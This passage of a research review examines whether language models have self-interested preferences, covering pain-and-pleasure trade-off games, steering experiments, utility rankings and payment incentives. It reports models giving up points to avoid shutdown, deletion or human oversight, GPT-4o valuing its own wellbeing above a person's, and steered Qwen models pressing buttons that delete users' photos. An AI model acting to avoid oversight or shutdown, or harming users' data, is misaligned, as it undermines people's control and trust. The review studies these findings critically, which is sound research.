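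Keeling and colleagues counted a trade-off when most of a model's replies switched away from points once the stipulated pain or pleasure passed some intensity. Cohere's Command R+ made trade-offs on all four scales, GPT-4o on three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both pain scales, and GPT-4o mini only for pleasure described in words. Llama 3.1 405B became less likely to take the points as the numerical intensity rose, but never enough to count as a trade-off.

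The researchers located each switch by fitting a curve in which the log odds of taking three points are β₀ + β₁x at intensity x. The switch is where the odds are even, at x = −β₀/β₁. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with pain given as a number, β₁ is −2.79, so each extra unit of pain multiplies the odds by e^(−2.79), or about 0.06. If the models were weighing pain against points, one point was worth as much as avoiding a pain of about 3 out of 10 for Claude and about 6 for Command R+.

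Llama 3.1 8B probably lost track of the game. It chose option 1, which was dominated, in 17% of the rounds with numerical pain, although it made no mistakes in the control.

### The same intensity in words and numbers

If a model treats the pain as bad for it, its choices should depend on how bad the pain is, not on how the prompt describes it. "Extremely mild" pain is presumably close to 1 out of 10, but GPT-4o took the three points in 48 of 50 runs when the pain was 1 out of 10 and in only 5 of 50 when it was "extremely mild". GPT-4o mini was also inconsistent about pleasure. It gave up a point in 45 of 50 runs when the pleasure was 1 out of 10, but in only 1 of 50 when it was "extremely mild".

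Command R+ never took the points when the pain was "extremely intense", but it took them in 49 of 50 runs when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that the model didn't distinguish between the two phrases as intended. They could easily have checked this by asking it to rank the eight phrases.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found an even larger effect in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The model took the three points in all 50 control runs, but almost never when they came with pain. It took them in 397 of 400 runs when pleasure was described in words, but in only 4 of 497 when pleasure was rated in numbers. Gemma would therefore give up a point for a pleasure rated 1 out of 10 but not for one described as exhilarating. One possible reason is that the numerical version always describes the top of the scale, even when the rating is 1.

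Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the model most likely to have weighed the pain itself. It switched from maximising points to avoiding pain at about 3 out of 10 on the numerical scale and between "mild" and "moderate" on the verbal scale, and these thresholds agree well. However, it never gave up a point for pleasure, however intense.

### Safety training, instructions and imitation

Claude 3 Opus provides the clearest evidence that training against harm affected the choices. It refused to play in 38 of 50 runs when the pain was "extremely intense", and in all 50 when the pleasure was. In one refusal in the pain game it wrote, "I will not engage with or encourage acts involving self-harm or pain". In one refusal in the pleasure game it mentioned addictive substances.

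Keeling and colleagues think similar training explains why Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided even the slightest pain. They attribute its indifference to pleasure to helpfulness training, which would favour the user's stated goal. Together, the two would produce a model that follows instructions unless someone might get hurt. This explanation fits Gemini well, but PaLM 2 behaved almost identically, and the researchers say Google had not fine-tuned it for safety, though it did have controls to limit toxic text. The explanation also doesn't account for why GPT-4o and Command R+ gave up points for pleasure.

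Models don't always avoid pain on a user's behalf, either. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models whether a user should accept various discomforts for money. For pain at half of the user's tolerance, models from the Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families began to accept at €1 to €5. GPT-4o's threshold was almost €150, and Mixtral refused altogether. This counts against a blanket rule of never choosing pain, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a few euros are worth more than a point in an imaginary game.

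The user's goal may also have been unclear to the models. A user who cared only about points would have no reason to mention pain, so a model could reasonably infer that the user wants it taken into account. That could explain why adding the sentence had such a large effect. But the same reasoning should apply to pleasure, which Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored. A fair test would compare a prompt saying that only points count with one that leaves the goal open.

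Models could also make these choices by imitating human text. Most people would give up a worthless point to avoid pain, and many would accept a little pain but not a lot. Keeling and colleagues consider the possibility that models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, and use this to mimic human choices without being motivated themselves. Seven of the nine models avoided pain more than they sought pleasure, which the researchers tentatively link to Western attitudes in the training text. However, this explanation is so flexible that it can account for a gradual response, a sharp switch or complete avoidance, though not easily for a model that accepts excruciating pain after refusing milder pain.

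### Looking for a cost inside the model

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) points out that existing tests, including this one, often lack a matched control without emotional content. The 2024 control removed the extra sentence. A better control would keep the sentence but replace the pain with something neutral, such as a change in screen colour. If models avoided that too, they would be reacting to the presence of a condition and not to pain.

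To look for a direct effect of pain on Gemma's choice, Bianco and Shiller built a steering vector from the difference between pleasure prompts and pain prompts. Their published averages imply that Gemma's probability of choosing 2 over 3 rose from 78% to 90% when they added a large multiple of the vector and fell to 42% when they subtracted one. Completely removing the component along this vector changed the probability by only about two percentage points, so the choice didn't depend much on it at that point in the model.

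Moving the activity towards pain made the model more likely to choose option 3, the option that comes with pain in this game. If the activity represented how bad the pain is, making it stronger should have pushed the model towards option 2 instead.

Tagliabue and colleagues isolated a pattern of activity associated with pain in 25 open models. It responded to harm directed at the model but not to a user's suffering, which is some evidence that models distinguish their own pain from other people's. The researchers then added the pattern to Qwen 2.5 models and offered them buttons with harmful effects, such as deleting the user's photos. Steered and fine-tuned models pressed harmful buttons in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% for unsteered models. They did so even when the button offered no relief, which an agent trying to escape pain would have no reason to do. The researchers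 concluded that the pattern mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) also offered models a button to relieve their pain, and found that they don't report injected pain states.

Experiments can also give the model unpleasant material to process. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let Claude models explore four virtual rooms. One held messages on topics the model had said it liked, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. The models' stated preferences generally matched where they went, including when the researchers added costs and rewards, but the match was closer for some models and conditions than for others. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) goes further, arguing that models behave robustly as though some things are good or bad for them, whether or not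 they are conscious. Both results make it more plausible in general that an option can be bad for the model itself, but they don't explain why Gemma's choices depended on whether a pleasure was expressed as a number or a word.

### Newer models and other penalties

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) played the same game with eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They replaced pain with penalties that might apply to an AI system, such as shutdown or human oversight, and pleasure with free time. They also included an intensity of zero, which removes the penalty or reward but leaves the sentence about it in the prompt.

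The table shows the intensity at which each model's fitted curve switches away from three points. "None" means the curve still favoured three points at intensity 10, and "below 0" means it favoured fewer points even at intensity 0.

| Attached to the choice | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing power | 2.3 | None | None | 1.4 | 6.6 |
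| Human oversight | 7.3 | None | None | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Loss of capabilities | 6.3 | None | None | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Shutdown | Below 0 | None | None | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of deletion | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Free time | Below 0 | None | None | None | None |

GPT-4o's curves imply that it took the three points only about 10% of the time when the shutdown or the free time was zero. Giving up a point for no free time is a dominated choice, and the wording is a more likely cause than a wish for leisure.

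In the deletion prompt, the rating is the probability of deletion, with 10 meaning certain deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the extra point at a 40% chance of deletion but not at 50%. If it was maximising expected value, it treated deletion as equivalent to losing between 2 and 2.5 points, since 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.4 = 2.5. That is consistent, but it is a very small loss for an agent that wants to continue existing. Claude Opus 4.1 refused even a 10% chance, which implies a loss of more than 10 points.

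A model might avoid deletion or shutdown just to keep earning points in later rounds. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that the game was in its final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points less often, although it should have taken them more often if this explanation were right. For GPT-5, the effect of losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers count as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect only weakened from −0.20 to −0.16, and they did a fifth as many runs at each intensity, so the effect may have lost significance because the sample was smaller. The published prompt for the capability penalty also defines its scale in terms of shutdown, which makes those results harder to interpret for every model.

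The researchers classed 26 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence as showing no trade-off. This category provides little evidence about maximisation, because it includes both models that almost always took the points and models that almost never did. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored every penalty except deletion, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, judging by its curves, rarely took the three points when any penalty was mentioned, even if the penalty was set at zero.

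OpenAI's models therefore came closer to maximising from one generation to the next, as they did with gambles. GPT-5 gave up the points consistently only when deletion was likely. Anthropic's models don't show the same trend. Sonnet 4.5, released after Opus 4.1, responded to far more of the penalties, though the two models belong to different product tiers. Mikaelson and colleagues deliberately avoided the words "pain" and "pleasure", so their results don't show how any of these models would answer the original prompts. All of the models now have successors.

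## Whether the payoff is the model's own

A high maximisation rate tells us which options a model picks. To conclude that the model is self-interested, we need three further premises:

1. The payoff reaches the model.
2. The model treats the payoff as good for itself.
3. The model picks the option for that reason.

The first premise is probably false in most of these experiments, but the argument can still hold with a weaker version. The other two premises are harder to test because most tasks never vary who receives the payoff.

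### Where the tokens go

When Johnson and Obradovich bought tokens for davinci-003, they paid OpenAI for credit to run the model on more prompts. The purchase didn't change the model itself. More runs could benefit the model, but nobody has shown that they do. In most of the other experiments, the money or points exist only in the prompt.

Scores in reinforcement learning do affect a model, because the developer uses them to adjust its parameters, but that adjustment doesn't necessarily benefit the model. The experimenters' tokens and points aren't used this way.

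A false promise can still appeal to self-interest, though, as when someone works for a wage that their employer secretly never intends to pay. So the argument requires only that the model represent the payoff as coming to itself, not that the payoff arrive. Even this weaker premise can fail, and seems to have failed when Qwen3-8B answered that it was indifferent between $20 and $30. Other models might also represent the money as something they can't receive, and name the larger sum anyway.

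### Rival explanations

A high maximisation rate has at least three other possible explanations. The model may be following a stated or implied instruction in the prompt to get as much as possible. It may be treating the prompt as an arithmetic problem whose answer is the larger number. Or it may be writing what a human subject would probably choose.

These explanations make different predictions when the payoff no longer goes to the model:

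| Explanation | Payoff goes to a stranger | Payoff goes to nobody | Payoff is hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest alone | Rate falls | Rate falls | Rate falls |
| Implied instruction | Stays high if the prompt still suggests that more is better | Same | Same |
| Arithmetic problem | No change | No change | No change |
| Imitating a person | Whatever people do for strangers, usually still the larger sum | Probably falls | Probably little change |

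A purely self-interested chooser has no reason to care whether a stranger gets 5 tokens or 10, so its choice would depend on incidental details such as the order of the options. A chooser that also cares about others would still pick 10. If a model usually picks the larger payoff for strangers, it can therefore maximise without a self-interested reason, though it may be self-interested as well.

Imitation is the hardest alternative explanation to distinguish from self-interest, because the people a model imitates are often self-interested. The two explanations predict different choices only where the model's situation differs from a person's.

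Some of the results already discussed differ from what self-interest alone predicts. Four of the nine models in Mikaelson and colleagues' token gambles chose much the same way whoever the recipient was. The others usually took extra care when the recipient was a person, which looks more like an adviser's caution than indifference to someone else's payoff. Davinci-003 also made nearly the same choices in 2022 whether the tokens were real or hypothetical.

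### What a line of persona text can do

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) argues that a language model is an implicit computational model of humans, which it calls *Homo silicus*. The model's training text is full of people deciding what to buy and how to bargain, and includes much of the published research on how people choose. Economists can therefore give the model a character and a situation and see what it does, much as they reason about an imaginary rational person.

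One of their experiments used dictator games. Before each game, the prompt told the model that it cared only about equity, that it cared about efficiency, or that it was self-interested. To see what these instructions require, suppose the model can choose between three allocations:

| Allocation | For the model | For the other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| B | 350 | 800 | 1,150 |
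| C | 600 | 100 | 700 |

Horton and colleagues ran games in which equity, efficiency and self-interest each favoured a different option. Models given a persona generally chose as instructed. With no persona, some models chose efficiently while others tended to be selfish.

A model told to be selfish can therefore maximise its own payoff, but its choices then show only that it followed the description. Consistent answers don't show that a preference is the model's own either. In another experiment, GPT-4 was given personas ranging from socialist to libertarian and judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. In about half of the combinations of persona and price, it gave the same answer all 100 times, but those answers reflected the politics that the researchers had assigned.

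One could object that the persona results don't show that a model has no preferences of its own, because an actor who plays a miser still has their own.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models for preference signals that persist across roles. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to that activity, to predict which of two tasks a model would choose as a helpful assistant. The same probe predicted choices under other personas, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, shifting the activity along the probe's direction changed which task the model chose.

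This suggests that the models have a shared way of representing that an option is preferred, and it is evidence against the view that each choice is a separate piece of mimicry. But what they prefer depends on the character, and the evil persona's different preferences use some of the same representation. Even if a payoff is represented as preferred, it might be good only from the point of view of whichever character the prompt has set up.

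### Who a task is for

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) measured how much a model values benefiting itself compared with others. They showed Qwen3-32B two tasks at a time and told it to pick one and complete it. Half of the 60 tasks were creative and half tedious. Each task came in several versions that differed in who it was for: a user needed the result, a third party would use it, the model was doing it for its own interest, or nobody would read it.

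The researchers estimated a utility for each beneficiary from 2,272 comparisons, allowing for tedium and for any bias towards one position. They then did the same for copies of the model that they had trained on invented documents about why people use chatbots. One copy, which they call antisocial, was trained on documents in which most users want to exploit others.

The table gives the differences in utility. The percentages show how often the model would pick the first kind of task over the second if the two were equally tedious and the estimates followed the standard logistic formula. The last row is the third row minus the second.

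| Comparison | Original model | Antisocial copy |
|---|---|---|
| User over third party | 1.57 (83%) | 0.15 (54%) |
| User over the model itself | 2.82 (94%) | 0.90 (71%) |
| User over nobody | 2.94 (95%) | 1.40 (80%) |
| The model itself over nobody | 0.12 (53%) | 0.50 (62%) |

The original model strongly preferred helping a user, but it barely distinguished a task done for its own interest from one whose output nobody would read. The published figures include no margin of error for this model, so the 0.12 gap between those two tasks may not be a real difference.

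If Qwen3-32B generally acted for its own benefit, the values in the last row should be large. The results fit the instruction explanation much better, since a model trained as an assistant would respond most to a user's need. But they don't show what the model would do with tokens. Writing a story "for its own interest" gives the model no payoff beyond having written the story, and a model that is indifferent to that payoff could still choose options that give it more tokens.

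The antisocial copy shows how easily the pattern can change. Its training documents were about people's motives for using chatbots, yet the model's preference for users over itself fell by about two thirds. This was mostly because it valued users less, since its preference for itself over nobody rose by only 0.38. Kumar and colleagues report that the preference patterns were less clean in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B.

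### GPT-4o's ranking of its own wellbeing

The best-known evidence that a model values itself comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. A single ranking accounted better for the answers of larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

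The researchers then worked out exchange rates between the wellbeing of different individuals, measured in years of healthy life. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the researchers describe it as selfish. If that description is right, the second premise has support, at least for GPT-4o.

The size of an exchange rate can be misleading, though. For each good, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

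U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity and a measures how quickly utility rises with it. Suppose two goods have the same a, equal to 0.2, and their values of b differ by 0.46. The exchange rate is then e^(0.46/0.2), or about 10 to 1. But Mazeika and colleagues also assume that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around its average. If that variation has a variance of 1 for both goods, the model would pick the favoured one only about 63% of the time when the quantities are equal. A slight lean can therefore look like an extreme priority.

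It is also unclear what a year of healthy life means for GPT-4o. The prompt required an answer of "A" or "B", so the model couldn't reply that the question made no sense.

Another result from the same paper points towards imitation. The models chose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money drops quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. People discount future money in much the same way. A person who waits five years has to go without the money and might die before receiving it. GPT-4o answers within a single exchange and doesn't have to wait, so its own situation gives it little reason to discount like this. It could have learned the pattern from human text.

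Mazeika and colleagues reject the idea that models are just repeating opinions, because scattered imitation shouldn't produce such an orderly ranking. They also found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, so the rankings are unlikely to be random noise. But a good simulation of one coherent character would also have orderly preferences, and a better model should simulate the character more consistently.

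### What an offer of payment changes

If a payoff is a reason for a model to act, offering one should change what the model does. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They told each model to choose one of two tasks and do it, but stopped it once it had named its choice. Promising that success at one task "will earn you a $1000 reward" made the models substantially more likely to choose that task.

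This is the clearest sign that a promised payoff can influence a model's choice. Self-interest also explains the result better than arithmetic does, since the other task came with no sum to compare. But threatening punishment also made models more likely to choose the task. If the punishment was for doing the task badly, a self-interested chooser would have picked the other task. A simpler explanation is that rewards and threats both signal that a task is important to whoever wrote the prompt.

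Once models were working on a task, money made some of them put in more effort but not others. For every model except Llama 3.1, threatening to take money away worked better than promising it. This resembles human loss aversion, which is unsurprising in systems that learned from human text, even though they have no money to lose.

Promising payment had even less effect on accuracy. Belotti and colleagues offered 23 models $0.50 for each correct answer on their effort tasks, and average accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 68.1% when the prompt ruled out payment. When the models were told that they were human participants, average accuracy was 68.6% both with and without the bonus. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) also found that neither tips nor threats had a meaningful effect on difficult academic benchmarks, although performance on individual questions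 sometimes changed dramatically.

A model can write a longer or shorter answer, and a reasoning model can work through a problem for longer. Nahum and colleagues found that some prompts changed the length of the answers. Belotti and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they explain their result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation.

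Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed an experiment to address this problem. They first had seven models rank outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality from terminal illness or saving 60 giant pandas from death. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the models' further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake.

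The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | First version preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort, against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

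The models could do better work, since a plea for effort improved it. But when an outcome they had ranked highly was at stake, their entries were no better than the ordinary entries used as a baseline for the plea. The result was similar when the models could reason before writing, which Zhou and Ackerman tested only for essays.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings are not desires of the kind that motivate animals. The experiment is strong evidence that we can't infer a motive from a consistent ranking alone. It is less direct evidence about self-interest, because the outcomes benefited people and animals or changed public policy. The next step is to repeat the competition with a prize that benefits the model. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, so a stated consequence can affect their performance, at least when developers have trained them to avoid it.

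### Preferences that developers didn't intend

The strongest case that models have interests of a kind comes from choices that don't involve a stated payoff. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they picked. This measures revealed preferences rather than stated ones. Kumar and colleagues took their format from this study.

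In one experiment, models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. Some items were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when both required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

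In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had first let models write about anything they liked, and most of the essays were contemplative. The researchers then wrote "leisure" questions that would call for similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these to all nine categories of real questions from Quora. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear.

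Wang and colleagues argue that these are private preferences, much like those of individual people. Developers earn money from models that do tedious work, so they have no reason to train an aversion to it. An assistant trained to be helpful should also prefer a person's practical question to an abstract reflection. It seems reasonable to call a preference the model's own if it is stable, carries over into action and serves neither the user nor the developer. The researchers take no position on whether the models experience anything.

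Both main findings have other possible explanations. The tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, have right answers, so a model that has learned to avoid mistakes would choose to sort 40 words instead of 80 because a longer list gives it more chances to go wrong. The researchers derived the leisure questions from text written by models, while the others came from the public. The same study found that models prefer well-written prompts, so part of the preference for the leisure questions may be for their style.

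These objections weaken the case for boredom and leisure, but the models still have stable tendencies that need explaining. Economists often use "preference" in a thin sense to mean just a pattern of choice, and these tendencies are preferences in that sense. Horton and colleagues' account could explain them too, since a simulated person would also dislike sorting words and enjoy writing about memory. The disagreement is partly about whether a preference that began as imitation can become the model's own. People pick up many of their tastes from others, so an origin in human text doesn't settle the question by itself.

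Even in the thin sense, a high maximisation rate doesn't show that a model is self-interested. The evidence for private preferences concerns kinds of work, not whether models want tokens, money or points.

Anthropic also reports tests of task preferences in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to Wang and colleagues, these tests cover only Claude models and five properties of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. The five properties don't include a payoff to the model. Kumar and colleagues based their list of beneficiaries on Anthropic's categories, and they compared a task for the user with one for the model, which is closer to a direct test of whose interests the model puts first.

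### A test that could decide

A better test would start with the simplest non-social choice, such as one between 5 and 10 tokens, and change only the recipient. The tokens could go to the model, another model, a stranger or nobody, in which case the experimenter would delete them immediately. The prompt would not specify a goal and would allow "no preference". It would also use both an accepting and a refusing wording, as in 2022.

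The larger payoff should also require more work. Suppose the model can take 5 tokens immediately or convert 40 numbers to Roman numerals for 10. A model that wants tokens for itself should do the conversions more often when it will receive the tokens than when nobody will. If it does them equally often, receiving the tokens wasn't its reason for doing them. Zhou and Ackerman's method could extend this test to the quality of the work, using a plea for effort to check that the model has room to improve.

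Imitation would still be a problem, because a simulated worker would also expect to be paid. One way to address this is to let a model choose between a reward that suits a person and one that suits its own circumstances. For example, it could work for an imaginary $1,000, which it would never receive, or for the chance to answer one of the contemplative questions that models tend to choose, which could follow in the same conversation. A model imitating a paid participant should work for the money, whereas one acting on its own revealed preferences should work for the question and keep doing so after it has seen which rewards actually arrive.

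The researchers would then repeat the test with different personas and with a probe like the one Gilg and colleagues built. Self-interest would be a much more convincing explanation if the model worked harder only for its own reward, if it did so across personas, and if the probe responded to the reward only when the model was the recipient. A behaviourist might be satisfied with the first two results. Someone who thinks interests require experience wouldn't accept even all three, because none of them shows that the model experiences anything when it receives the reward.

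Researchers should also run the test on successive releases from one product line, ideally with versions from before and after each stage of training. If newer models chose the larger sum more often regardless of who received it, they would have become better at the task or at following implied goals. A growing gap between how often they chose it for themselves and how often they chose it when nobody received it would be evidence of growing self-interest. The test wouldn't be expensive, as Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 on model calls for 20 models.
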